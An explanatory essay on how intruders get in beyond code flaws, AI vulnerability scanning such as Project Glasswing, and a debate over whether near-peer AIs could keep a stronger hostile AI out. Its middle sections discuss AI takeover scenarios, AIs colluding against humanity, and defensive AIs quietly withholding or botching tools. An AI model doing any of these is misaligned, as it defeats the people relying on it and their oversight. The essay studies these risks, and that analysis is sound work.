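# Ways into computer systems that code scanning does not reach, and what they mean for AI-based defense

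## What does code scanning examine, and what does it leave out?

Code scanning examines a program's source code, the text that programmers write, for mistakes that an attacker could use to break in. Intruders can also get in without such mistakes, by logging in with stolen passwords, finding cloud storage that somebody left open to the public, or telephoning an employee and lying. For a long time scanners were programs that applied fixed rules. AI models now scan code too, and in 2026 they have found many serious mistakes, some in software that experts had been checking for twenty years. Because of these results, some writers expect that defenders with good AI models could repair enough of the world's software to keep even a stronger, hostile AI out of it, but repairing code would not close the other ways in.

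### The ways into one small company

An imaginary furniture retailer has a web shop, a cloud account where it keeps its order records, and a help desk that employees phone when they can't log in. The retailer's attack surface is all the points where an outsider could try to get into these systems. (The *attack surface* entry from NIST, the US standards agency, also includes points where an attacker could extract data or cause some effect.) An intruder first wants a foothold, which is the initial unauthorized access that makes further steps possible.

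One way in is through the web shop's program. Suppose the program puts whatever a visitor types in the search box straight into a command to the customer database. A visitor who types a fragment of database language instead of "oak table" can make the database return the whole customer list. The programmer's mistake is a code flaw, known in security reports as a vulnerability. A working method of using the flaw is called an exploit. If an intruder exploits the flaw before the program's maker has released a fix, the flaw is called a zero-day.

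Other routes do not depend on a mistake in any program. An administrator may have set the folder with the order records to public, so anyone with the address can download them. This is a misconfiguration, meaning that the software works as designed but a setting leaves the records exposed. An employee may have reused a work password on a hobby forum, and criminals may later have stolen the forum's passwords. Passwords, digital keys and access tokens are all credentials, which a system uses to check who or what is asking for access, and it will accept a correct one from a thief. An attacker may also call the help desk, claiming to be the new warehouse manager who has lost their phone and needs a login reset.

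How much of this counts as a "vulnerability" depends on the definition. CVE, the catalogue that assigns reference numbers to publicly known vulnerabilities, counts only weaknesses in "computational logic (e.g., code)", as quoted on NIST's *Vulnerabilities* page, and the usual fix is to change the code. Other definitions from NIST are broader and include weaknesses in security procedures and internal controls. Under those definitions, a help desk's failure to verify callers is a vulnerability, but it will never get a CVE number or appear in the totals that AI companies publish.

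### What an AI scanner takes in and returns

A rule-based scanner compares code with a list of known bad patterns. It is good at catching common mistakes like the one in the search box. AI scanners instead follow data as it moves between parts of a program, much as a human reviewer would.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic does this. The team puts the program and its source code in a container, an isolated computing environment with no internet access, and asks the model, in roughly those words, to find a security vulnerability. The model reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be, runs the program to test the guess, and tries again if it was wrong. It finally returns either a statement that it found nothing or a report with a working demonstration and the steps to reproduce it.

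To save effort, the model first ranks every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that processes raw data from the internet may get a 5. Several copies of the model then each start from a different file, and a final copy checks their reports and discards the trivial ones.

One of the flaws was in FFmpeg, a library that many services use to decode video. FFmpeg keeps a table of which "slice" of the picture each block of pixels belongs to. The table can hold numbers up to 65,535, and the code uses 65,535 to mark positions with no slice. Real videos have only a handful of slices per frame, so no slice gets that number. But an attacker can build a frame with 65,536 slices, the last of which is numbered 65,535. The decoder then treats a neighboring block that doesn't exist as real and writes data outside the memory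 meant for it. The flaw dated from 2010, and every automated test and human reviewer since had missed it, although the source code contains everything needed to spot it. Carlini and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily turn this flaw into a working exploit.

The commercial version works similarly. According to Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* (2026), a customer picks a code repository and starts a scan. For each finding, the customer gets an explanation, severity and confidence ratings, steps to reproduce the problem, and patch instructions. Since August 2026, a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5, has been available for these scans. Customers receive its findings but can't use the model directly, as The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports.

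### Project Glasswing and its backlog

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, giving about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was withholding from the public. Most of the partners make widely used software. Anthropic also scanned open-source projects itself. Anyone may read the code of these projects, and volunteers maintain many of them. By late May the partners had found more than ten thousand flaws that they rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla alone fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser.

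A public dashboard covers the open-source half. On November 2, 2026, it listed 37,966 candidates (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw before anyone has checked it. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the candidates and confirmed 6,009 as real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 candidates to the maintainers of 680 projects, and well over half of those candidates had not been through outside review. Maintainers had released fixes for 629.

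The published entries describe mistakes in programs: writes past the end of a memory buffer, faulty checks of security certificates, and a flaw that let people bypass the login of the chat program Rocket.Chat. A flaw in the publishing program Ghost closely resembles the one in the retailer's search box, since it let visitors read the database without logging in.

The security company VulnCheck harshly criticizes these results in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which counts only 217 fixes, 15 of them since early September, while the list of findings grew by nearly 12,000. Of the 442 CVE entries that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic, it knows of two that attackers have exploited, including the Ghost flaw. The maintainer of curl, a widely used download tool, has a similar complaint. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security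 Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that of 34 findings the maintainer had reviewed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity.

The figures 217 and 629 differ mostly because they count different things. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, found that VulnCheck had used only the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, whereas Anthropic's own total includes every reported flaw for which a fix has since come out. The higher number seems the better measure of repairs, and it is growing. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gives 97 fixes for 1,596 reports in late May, about 6%. By November the share had reached about 12%, so even on this higher count, seven of every eight reported flaws had no fix. Neither number includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products.

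Scanning finds possible flaws faster than people can review and fix them. By October, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), the company had found over 29,000 candidates and reviewed about 6,000 by hand. Some maintainers had already asked it to slow down. Repairs go faster when a company owns the code. In the first three weeks of the commercial scanner's public beta, customers used it to patch over 2,100 flaws.

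AI can write patches too, with mixed results so far. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on repairing six complex flaws. The models seldom closed every known way of exploiting a flaw without breaking something in the program. The paper deliberately used hard cases, and stronger models have come out since, so the result probably understates how well AI can now fix ordinary bugs.

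A patch protects the retailer only once the retailer installs it, and some equipment may never get one. Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* gives the example of internet-connected appliances and industrial machines, whose flaws are easy to find and sometimes impossible to patch. The essay advises putting such devices behind a strict firewall and giving each part of a system only the access it needs. Both measures are matters of configuration and permissions.

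### Where the other weaknesses are

Code scanners are limited in two ways. One is skill, where they are improving fast. *Source Code Analysis Tools*, a guide from the software-security nonprofit OWASP, lists faulty login checks and access rules as hard for scanners to find. That was a fair description of rule-based scanners, but the flaw AI found in Rocket.Chat is of this kind. According to Anthropic, AI models' scores on one academic test of finding vulnerabilities rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026.

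Code scanning is also limited by its input. OWASP notes that scanners often miss configuration problems because the code doesn't contain them. A more capable model reading the same files would miss them too. *AI-Driven Code Analysis*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes the same point about Anthropic's scanner. Many security failures come from system configuration, login processes, infrastructure and user behavior, which a tool that analyzes source code can't observe.

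Even when a scanner finds a flaw, how dangerous it is depends on who holds which credentials and how the owner has set the program up, which is hard to judge from the source code. Mythos Preview rated a flaw in Temporal, a program that coordinates long-running tasks, as critical. Temporal's maintainers rated it low because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential to use it. Help Net Security reports a similar downgrade for the storage program MinIO, and of 27 findings with CVE numbers, 13 turned out less severe than Mythos Preview had rated them.

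A test by XBOW, a company that sells security testing of live websites, supports the same conclusion. XBOW gave Mythos Preview web applications with known flaws, sometimes without the source code and sometimes without the running site. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the model did worse without the running site than without the source code, although every flaw was in the code. This result serves XBOW's commercial interest, but it is plausible because a running site shows how the program behaves as its owner has installed it.

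The table sets out the main classes of weakness, with the furniture retailer in mind.

| Class of weakness | Where the defect is | Who can see it | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the retailer's own program | Source code of the web shop | Its developers, with or without a scanner; outsiders who probe the site | Its developers |
| Flaw in bought or open-source software | The maker's source code | The maker; anyone at all, if the code is open | The maker writes the fix, then the retailer installs it |
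| Misconfiguration | Settings of a running server or cloud account | Administrators; outsiders, if the system faces the internet | Administrators |
| Stolen credential | Wherever the copy is, such as a criminal's password list | The thief; often nobody at the retailer until someone uses it | Administrators, by canceling and replacing it |
| Excessive permission | The identity and access setup: accounts, login rules and permissions | Administrators; an intruder who already has a foothold | Administrators, once they know what access each job needs |
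| Weak supplier | The supplier's systems, and the access the retailer has given it | The supplier; the retailer sees only its own side | The supplier; the retailer can narrow or end the access |
| Deceived employee | The help desk's procedure and one person's judgment during a call | Managers who test the procedure; a caller who tries it | Managers, by changing the procedure; the employee, by refusing |

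The last column is important for AI-based defense. When the maker of a popular program fixes a code flaw, the fix protects everyone who installs it. But a publicly accessible storage folder or an account with too many permissions belongs to one company, and someone with authority there has to change it.

Anthropic's May update on Glasswing recommends stricter default settings, detailed logs and multi-factor authentication (a login that needs a second proof besides the password), since these help whether or not a particular patch arrives in time. According to the same update, Mythos Preview helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after an attacker took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. So AI models can help against deception, but scanning the bank's source code would have been no use in this case.

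### Borderline cases

Some of the weaknesses in the lower rows of the table do leave traces in code. For example, a programmer may have typed the order database's password directly into the web shop's program. Scanners can find such secrets, and OWASP's list includes several tools that look for them. But part of the fix is outside the code, because even after the programmer deletes the line, the password keeps working until an administrator changes it at the database.

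Cloud settings can be code as well. Many companies describe their cloud accounts in text files, known as infrastructure as code, from which a program creates the actual servers, folders and permissions. If the retailer works this way, the setting that makes its folder public is a line in a file, and a scanner can flag it before the folder exists. *What Is SAST?*, by the cloud-security vendor Wiz, describes scanners that read configuration files together with program code and look for poor settings in both. But the file records the intended setup. If an administrator later opens a private folder by hand to help a supplier and forgets to close it, the file still lists the folder as private, and only a check of the live account will reveal the difference.

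Permissions are harder for a scanner to judge. A file may show that the retailer's nightly sales report runs under a service account (an account for a program instead of a person) and that this account is allowed to delete order records. A good AI scanner might well flag that permission as odd for a report. But whether the account needs it may depend on how the retailer's staff use the account, which the file doesn't record.

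Software makers can also prevent some misconfigurations by changing their code. If a storage program makes every new folder private by default, fewer customers will expose one by accident. This is the closest thing to a single fix for all customers, but it doesn't protect folders that are already public or that customers make public on purpose.

So "outside source code" is a matter of degree. A scanner can easily find a password written into a program, but not one on a criminal's list. The help desk is even further removed from source code. An AI model could read its written procedure and point out that a caller needs only a name and a date of birth to get a new login, but it couldn't tell from the document whether the employee who takes the call follows the procedure.

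## Why do some people expect near-peer AIs to keep a stronger AI out?

A hostile AI can't exploit a flaw that somebody has already removed, however clever the AI is. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, builds on this idea in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). The essay answers *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published that April. In the scenario's darker ending, an AI called Consensus-1 gains control of the world and in 2030 kills nearly everyone with engineered diseases.

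Buterin objects that the leading AI in this story becomes enormously powerful while everyone else's defenses hardly improve. If the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to put air filters and disease sensors in buildings. The defenders would then have a near-peer AI, meaning one somewhat weaker than the strongest. But Consensus-1 could switch the sensors off if it could hack them, so Buterin also has to show that defenders can secure their computers. (Buterin sets two further conditions: Consensus-1 must not already run all the police and armed forces, and it must not have persuaded people to stop defending themselves.)

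### Finding the bugs before release

Buterin expects the "endgame" of cybersecurity to favor defense strongly. At present, developers release programs that contain flaws, and attackers and defenders then compete to find them. If good bug-finders are openly available, a developer can run one automatically on every code change and fix what it finds before release. Attackers would then be searching code that a comparable tool has already checked. Buterin accepts that attackers would find a great many flaws if they alone had a superhuman bug-finder.

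Buterin also notes that developers increasingly use sandboxing, which confines a program so that a flaw in it gives an intruder little access to the rest of the machine. He adds that the number of bugs per thousand lines of code has been falling among developers who use the best security techniques. The bug figures are weak evidence because they come from a survey by an AI research tool and leave out the many developers who don't use those techniques.

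Buterin names two kinds of bugs that would survive even in this world. The first kind arises because human intentions are complicated, so the hard part is stating what a program should do. A furniture retailer's software may perfectly follow its rules about who can see customers' addresses, even though nobody thought the rules through. The second kind is in components that aren't critical to security. Companies will probably use better tools to write more of this code, or to write it more cheaply, and leave it about as buggy as before.

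According to Buterin, neither exception matters when the question is whether an attacker can take full control of "the thing keeping us alive". This is presumably because people will pay to secure such a system, and because the basic requirement, keeping outsiders from controlling it, is easy to state.

Buterin also answers readers who find this too optimistic. AI 2027 describes a hundred million superintelligent copies that think 2,400 times faster than people. He argues that if they can't write code without security flaws, superintelligence must be much weaker than the scenario implies. This is a good reply to someone who thinks secure code is impossible in principle. It is weaker evidence that near-peer AIs could write such code, because the copies in the scenario are on the side that defenders need to keep out.

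In a May 2026 post quoted in EtherWorld's *Vitalik Buterin Predicts AI-Secured Blockchain Future*, Buterin rejects the claim that AI bug-finding makes secure code impossible. He acknowledges being more optimistic than most leading security specialists, and he kept this position after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Bankless (2026) reports that his main reason is formal verification, which means writing a mathematical proof, checkable by computer, that a program exactly meets its specification. Such proofs used to take experts years, but AI could make them much easier to produce. Buterin would reserve the most rigorous treatment for a small core of each system and sandbox the less important parts around it.

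Some security writers share the long-run expectation. Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (2026) predicts that, after a more dangerous period, finding and fixing flaws will become a normal part of writing software and defenders who use AI will have the advantage.

### The premises

To get from better bug-finding to a stronger AI that can't break in, the argument needs three premises:

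1. Near-peer AIs find most of the flaws that the leading AI finds.
2. Developers release fixes, and owners install them, before the leading AI uses the flaws.
3. Intruders gain their footholds mainly through code flaws.

Buterin defends the first premise at some length and says a little about the second. He never states the premise about footholds, but unless it holds, flawless code wouldn't keep an intruder out. Stolen passwords, bad settings and deceived employees cast doubt on this premise in particular.

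### How much would near-peers miss?

Timothée Chauvin's *Vulnerabilities and exploits* explains why AI might change the balance between attackers and defenders. An attacker's arsenal consists of the flaws that the attacker has found and defenders have not. When finding flaws took scarce human labor, each side examined a small part of the world's code, so they seldom found the same flaws. AI makes it practical to search nearly all of that code, and if defenders find every flaw, attackers have none left to use.

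An invented example shows how much depends on the word "everything". Suppose a program has 100 severe flaws, and attackers and defenders each find 10 at random. Their finds will overlap by about one, so the attackers will have about nine flaws that the defenders missed. Now suppose AI raises the defenders' total to 90 and the attackers' to 95. If the two sides' finds are still independent, the defenders will miss a tenth of the attackers' 95, which leaves the attackers nine or ten, about as many as before.

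Defenders do better if they tend to find the same flaws as attackers, which Chauvin expects when both use the same model on the same code. If attackers find 95 flaws and defenders find 90 of those, the attackers have only five left. But a stronger AI is a different model, and the flaws left to it are the ones the near-peer can't find. Finding most flaws may therefore not be enough to protect a program that an intruder can reach directly. Sandboxing helps because an intruder may need a separate flaw to get out of each sandbox.

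Chauvin's best guess is that Mythos Preview and earlier methods together found 70–80% of the severe flaws in the code they reviewed, in which case no later model will find as many old flaws as Mythos did. Chauvin argues that severe flaws are usually easy to spot once somebody reads the right file, and that earlier models missed many only because nobody had pointed them at the code. Exceptions include errors that depend on the exact timing of two operations and weaknesses in cryptographic protocols. If this guess is roughly right, each new generation of models gains less from being ahead.

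Other evidence points the same way. Schneier on Security reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already on general sale, comparable to Mythos, and that the company Aisle reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models. (It is easier to reproduce a flaw after someone has announced it than to find it in the first place.)

Defenders can also block flaws that no one has found yet. The security specialist Jack Cable, in a talk that AI Engineer (2026) summarizes, says nearly all the flaws that leading models find belong to familiar classes. One such class is the buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. A programming language that checks every write prevents the whole class, including overflows that only a stronger AI would have noticed. To block such classes, a near-peer doesn't need to be as good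 as the stronger AI at finding flaws.

### Would the fixes arrive in time?

Attackers can find a flaw by comparing a program's versions before and after the published fix, then attack whoever hasn't updated. Chauvin expects this to make 2026 and 2027 rough, because AI also speeds up writing exploits. In 2025, around 4,000 published flaws had a "critical" rating, while the US cybersecurity agency CISA added only about 240 to its catalog of flaws that attackers had actually used. Chauvin attributes most of that gap to attackers' lack of time, which AI agents could make up for.

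Scanning new programs before release avoids the problem, since a flaw fixed before release needs no update. The problem remains for code already in use, as Project Glasswing's backlog shows. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* points out that attackers can never use a flaw again once it is patched, but that AIs aren't yet very good at patching.

The economist Robin Hanson expects this interval to be very unpleasant. In his 2026 Overcoming Bias post *The Coming Hackastrophe*, he says programmers have known for decades how to write fairly secure software but have usually been in too much of a hurry to do it. The resulting holes did limited harm because exploiting them took so much human work. AI removes that protection, and security experts have told him that finding and using holes in insecure systems is much easier than patching them. AI can help companies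 rewrite their programs around safer designs, but this takes time, and AI has little secure software to learn from. So for perhaps a few years most software could be easy to hack, and companies would respond by withdrawing programs or removing features.

Something like this happened in October 2026. *Hack Apocalypse Now* (Krugman, 2026) quotes a Reuters report that government websites in Europe and elsewhere went offline after the developers of PHP, a programming language that many websites use, disclosed critical flaws. The flaws had been there for years until somebody found them with AI. The developers released fixes at the same time, but technology companies warned that some hackers were already exploiting the flaws. This was one episode involving one language, far from the general retreat that Hanson predicts, but the mechanism is the same.

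A reader replying to Hanson suggested a different kind of defense. AI could watch large volumes of traffic for unusual access patterns and block an intruder before serious damage, even before anyone repairs the code. The intruder would still gain a foothold but might not get much further.

Hanson and Buterin disagree less than it seems, because Buterin also expects attackers to find many bugs in the short term if they alone have the best tools. The outcome depends on whether the endgame that favors defense arrives before an AI that wants to break in. Buterin says the case for defense gets stronger the longer superhuman AI takes to arrive, and Kokotajlo agrees.

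Some owners may not be ready even then. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) examines "trailing-edge" organizations, which spend little on security because they have never seemed worth attacking. They become worth attacking as AI makes attacks cheaper, but the paper predicts that many will invest more in security only after suffering substantial damage. Chauvin notes that critical infrastructure also relies on devices that rarely or never get updates, so life-supporting systems aren't necessarily better protected. This is a problem for Buterin's claim that people will hold such systems to a higher standard than ordinary software. They may well do so when they build new ones, but much of the old equipment will still be running.

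### A six-month lead

Kokotajlo reposted Buterin's essay on the forum LessWrong as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025) and replied to it passage by passage in the comments. Kokotajlo accepts that a friendly rival AI could prepare countermeasures to any particular attack, but thinks AI might improve so fast during this period that even a six-month lead would probably be too much for the defenders to overcome. The stronger AI could think of a strategy they had missed, or sabotage their preparations. Kokotajlo would be more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of the leader, but at least one of them would still need an AI that really served its users. Kokotajlo expects that making an AI trustworthy would set a careful company back by more than those three months.

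The researcher Tom Davidson argues that a takeover needs physical infrastructure, which takes years to build, so a defender six months behind should have time to catch up. This seems reasonable for factories and drones but is less reassuring for computers, because an intrusion needs no construction. A stronger AI that gets into a network during those six months may also still be there afterwards, since patching the flaw it used doesn't remove it.

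Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, doubts that anyone would have built the defenses beforehand. Yudkowsky hadn't read Buterin's essay and was addressing anyone who expects defensive AI to stay ahead as long as progress is gradual. Chatbots had apparently drawn some people into psychosis, and Yudkowsky asks why nobody had first built an AI to talk them out of it. Yudkowsky's second example is that governments didn't end risky virus research even after Covid-19.

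Code scanning probably supports Buterin's argument better than either of these. Software companies lose money when attackers exploit their products, and Project Glasswing gave some of them a head start, which Mozilla used to repair Firefox. Yudkowsky's point applies better to the trailing-edge organizations, which have no comparable incentive until something goes wrong.

### Who supplies the defensive AI?

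Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, objects that in AI 2027 all the best AIs have joined one coalition, so the defensive tools would have to come from them. If one of these tools stood in the way of a takeover, the AIs could fail to invent it or could produce a poor version. Demski doubts that having more AI companies would solve this, because they would all train their AIs with similar methods on similar data.

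Buterin would partly agree, since his essay says defense is unrealistic if one actor gets far ahead, and so favors spreading AI capabilities widely. Kokotajlo answers that in the scenario, the leading companies buy up, partner with or crush their rivals during 2028. By the time anyone can build the defensive AI, the hostile one may already be working against them.

To find out whether an AI is holding back, Davidson suggests asking it for the 50 most promising defensive projects and having human experts draw up their own list. If the AI had left out a good idea, developers would have grounds for suspicion and could train it not to do so again. Davidson admits that a company probably wouldn't go to this much trouble. Kokotajlo thinks the omissions would prove nothing, since experts disagree about which projects matter. OpenAI, for example, doesn't pursue every reform that outsiders consider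 important, and few people take this as evidence that it is plotting against them.

Sabotage is harder with code in one respect, because people can run an exploit to see whether it works, and a computer can check a proof without anybody trusting the AI that wrote it. Formal verification, which Buterin prefers, is therefore a better answer to Demski than bug-finding alone, since people can't tell whether a scanner has hidden a flaw or missed it. But the commenter Thane Ruthenis, discussing tools that a superintelligence might give people to enforce a bargain, warns that even mathematically verifiable tools could exploit bugs in the checking program or mislead people about what the tools do.

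Having several rival AIs wouldn't necessarily help either. The researcher Lukas Finnveden expects that if all of them were hostile, they would cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Davidson replies that any one of them could instead make a deal with people and inform on the others. Finnveden supports offering such deals but doubts that people would offer enough.

In the scenario, both the company that built the hostile AI and the US government trust it. An AI that officials have already given accounts and permissions has much less need to break in. Kokotajlo also points out that secure computers wouldn't be enough to keep a country safe. Even if France's power grid withstood every hack, France would still face an army of robots built with American and Chinese industry. Buterin has a more modest goal than complete safety. He argues that a good chance of an attack partly failing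 might be enough to deter the AI from trying.

### Code as one layer

The commenters on LessWrong mostly argue about timing, trust and alliances. Security writers have raised a more basic objection, that systems can also be weak outside their source code. In April 2026 the news site Dark Reading made this case in *Glasswing Secured the Code. The Rest is on You*. The article praises Mythos Preview's work on the old flaw in FFmpeg, but argues that most real breaches have other causes, including misconfigurations, leaked passwords, unreviewed permissions, and forgotten connections between services. It adds that attackers don't need sophisticated AI to exploit these.

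The Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI* accepts Buterin's conclusion for an ideal case, where a perfect defender designs and runs a system that even a perfect attacker can't enter, but notes that important systems are still often misconfigured or out of date after decades of effort. Manheim, in *Security Complacency Meets Frontier AI*, lists compromised employees among the threats and describes how language models had begun to automate scams by 2024. Chauvin expects code flaws to run out eventually, but thinks AI intrusions into live networks may remain a big problem for a long time.

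Formal verification shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose a developer proves that a water utility's login program admits only people who enter a valid password. A thief with a stolen password can still get in, even though the proof is correct, because the stolen password is valid.

Buterin's two exceptions could also cover more than the essay suggests. A permission broader than an employee's job requires is arguably a flaw of the first kind, because the computer is correctly enforcing a rule that nobody thought through. Deciding who should have access to a water utility's pumps may be as complicated as deciding anything else about the utility. The exception for less important components is harmless only if an intruder can't use them to reach the important ones. An intruder who gets into the utility's office email may find a password for the control system. Going from the first compromised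 machine or account to others is called lateral movement. Sandboxes and separate networks can prevent it, but only if administrators set them up and maintain them properly.

The argument would have a problem even if its premise about footholds were true as stated. Suppose 80% of today's footholds came through code flaws, and defenders removed every flaw. Ordinary criminals might well give up or look for easier targets, but a determined AI could use the routes behind the other 20%, so defenders would have to close those too.

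Someone who shares Buterin's outlook could reply that near-peer AIs will work on the other layers too, since an AI able to refit the world's buildings should be able to find an overly broad permission. Dark Reading similarly calls for AI to examine accounts and settings with the same understanding of purpose that Mythos applies to code. This argument is broader than the one about finding bugs before release, because the AI would need access to each organization's live systems, and someone there would have to act on what it found.

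## How do intruders get in, according to breach investigations?

After a break-in, a company may hire investigators to work out how it happened. They examine login records, emails and any programs the intruder left behind. With enough evidence, they can identify the initial access vector, the route by which the intruder first got in. In two large collections of such cases published in 2026, exploited code flaws started a little under a third of the intrusions, more than any other single route. Most of the intrusions therefore did not start with code flaws, as the argument from bug-finding to safety requires them to.

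### The two collections

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries between November 2024 and October 2025. Verizon, a US telecommunications company, investigates some of these cases itself and gets others from nearly a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and firms that help companies recover from attacks. It also collects cases in bulk from public extortion campaigns. A case counts as a breach only if data demonstrably reached someone who shouldn't have had it, so the count excludes intruders who obtained no data.

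Verizon's figures on intruders' first steps exclude breaches that employees caused by mistake or by abusing their access, which leaves about 20,000 breaches. This removes only roughly 230 misconfigurations, such as databases put online without access controls. Misconfigurations made up 13% of the mistakes, while 61% involved sending data to the wrong person.

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* is narrower. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, drew its figures from more than 500,000 hours of its own investigations into targeted attacks during 2025. The percentages cover only cases where investigators could identify the first step. Mandiant counts an attack as an exploit only if the flaw has a CVE number. The flaw in the furniture retailer's own search box would have no such number, so Mandiant lists attacks of that type under "other".

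The table shows how the intrusions began. The last row is whatever remains after the categories that each company reports.

| First step | Verizon, all | Mandiant, all | Mandiant, cloud cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited code flaw | 31% | 32% | 6% |
| Stolen or abused credentials | 13% | 9% | 16% |
| Phishing (deceptive emails and similar messages) | 16% | 6% | 15% |
| Deception by a live person, usually by phone | 6% | 11% | 23% |
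| Compromised supplier | no separate figure | 5% | 17% |
| Insider | set aside | 6% | 14% |
| Foothold left by an earlier intruder | no separate figure | 10% | no separate figure |
| Compromised website or malicious advertisement | no separate figure | 8% | no separate figure |
| Everything else | 34% | 13% | 9% |

### Exploits in first place

These figures suggest that code flaws matter considerably. Exploits started 20% of breaches in Verizon's previous report, so their share has grown by more than half in one year. Credential abuse fell from 22% to 13%, and according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), this is the first time in the report's 19-year history that it has not been the most common way in. Most breaches still have causes other than code flaws, as Dark Reading claims, but no single one of those causes is now as common as exploits.

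Part of the change is probably due to how Verizon classifies and collects cases. This year it added live deception to its list of first steps, which took some cases away from credential abuse. Under the old list, credential abuse would have stood at 16%. Verizon also took on new contributors and collected more cases in bulk, and a campaign that uses one flaw against hundreds of companies adds hundreds of exploit cases. But Mandiant found almost the same share for exploits in its own investigations, where they have been the most common way in for six years running. The size of the share therefore looks reliable, even if the sudden rise is overstated.

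Stolen credentials play a larger role in breaches than their share of initial access suggests. Verizon found credential abuse at some stage in 39% of breaches, three times the share that began with it. Exploits of code flaws appeared at some stage in 32% of breaches and were the first step in 31%. Intruders seem to use code flaws mostly to get in, but use credentials both to get in and to move around afterwards. Verizon also reviewed a standard catalog's techniques for stealing credentials or gaining more privileges inside a network, and found that installing patches helps against about 10% of them, while restricting permissions helps against about 65%.

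In the cloud, the order is almost reversed. Only 6% of the cloud intrusions that Mandiant investigated began with an exploit, while 23% began with a phone call. This is probably because cloud providers run and patch much of the software, while their customers are responsible for accounts and access rules.

The pattern also differs by industry. In Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026), exploits account for 38% of first steps in manufacturing, 34% in education, 22% in finance and 20% in healthcare.

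### Old flaws and zero-days

Some exploited flaws are zero-days, and others are flaws that the maker fixed long ago but the owner never patched. AI bug-finding can help much more with zero-days than with the older flaws. Neither company reports how many of its exploit cases involved each kind, so any estimate has to rely on less direct evidence.

Much of that evidence concerns old flaws. Verizon looked at how more than 13,000 organizations dealt with the flaws in CISA's catalog of exploited flaws, which are among the most urgent to patch. In 2025 organizations fully patched 26% of the catalog flaws that scanners found on their systems, down from 38% the year before. They patched another 58% on only some machines and left 16% unpatched. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43.

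Verizon attributes the slower patching to the volume of work. The median organization had 16 catalog flaws to fix, up from 11 a year earlier. A second dataset of over a billion scan records, which counts each affected machine separately, shows 35% of the flaws still open after four weeks, up from 27%. About 9% looked as if nobody would ever fix them. In every year since 2022, between 60% and 70% were still open after one week, however much organizations had spent on better procedures. Verizon suggests that organizations may not be able to patch much faster than this.

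Attackers take advantage of slow patching. Verizon had records of recent attacks on 991 of the catalog flaws, and attackers tried to exploit nearly half of them almost every day. Four out of five of the flaws attacked this often had CVE numbers before 2024, so owners had had about two years to patch them. Help Net Security also attributes the growth in exploits to slow patching rather than AI, because the data end before the surge in AI bug-finding.

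Zero-days are more prominent in Mandiant's evidence. The three flaws it saw attackers exploit most often in 2025 were in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft, and attackers were apparently using all three before a fix existed. Mandiant also estimates that attackers now first exploit a flaw an average of seven days before its fix comes out, according to *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026), a summary by another security company, Positive Technologies.

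An average like this can mislead, since a few flaws that attackers used secretly for months will pull it down a long way. Verizon's review of the year mentions an analysis in which attackers had used 29% of the catalog flaws before public disclosure, which leaves 71% that they used only afterwards. Zero-days also go on being useful once they are public. According to Mandiant, at least four groups exploited the SAP flaw before the fix and six more did so after it. For the Microsoft flaw, the numbers were at least two before and three after. (These are counts of groups and not of victims, so they don't show when most of the damage happened.)

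If a near-peer AI had found the SAP flaw in 2024, SAP could have released a fix before any of the four early groups attacked, and customers who installed it promptly would have been safe from all ten groups. But finding flaws doesn't help when the flaw is already known and has had a patch for two years. Finding more may also do harm for a while, because each new finding adds to a backlog that organizations already can't clear.

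Buterin's plan to catch flaws before release would avoid the queue, and Verizon's data give it some support. 89% of organizations had to patch at least one catalog flaw involving memory safety, such as a buffer overflow, which a safer programming language would have prevented. But software makers can be slow too. Even at companies with well-organized development, half of the flaws in the three most widespread categories typically take six or seven months to fix.

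### What would remain without exploits?

If near-peer AIs prevented every intrusion that began with an exploit and nothing else changed, 69 of every 100 breaches in Verizon's data would remain. In Mandiant's data, 68 of every 100 would remain overall, and 94 of every 100 in the cloud. By industry, the number remaining would range from 62 in manufacturing to 80 in healthcare.

This calculation may understate what code scanning could prevent, because cases in other categories may also have begun with a code flaw. An earlier intruder may have used an exploit to get the foothold that a later one took over. A criminal may have used one to break into a supplier or to plant something on a website. If every case in those three categories, and everything under "other", began with a code flaw that AI could have removed, only phone calls, phishing, stolen credentials and insiders would remain. They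 add up to 32 of Mandiant's 100 cases overall and 68 of 100 in the cloud. The same reasoning leaves 35 of Verizon's.

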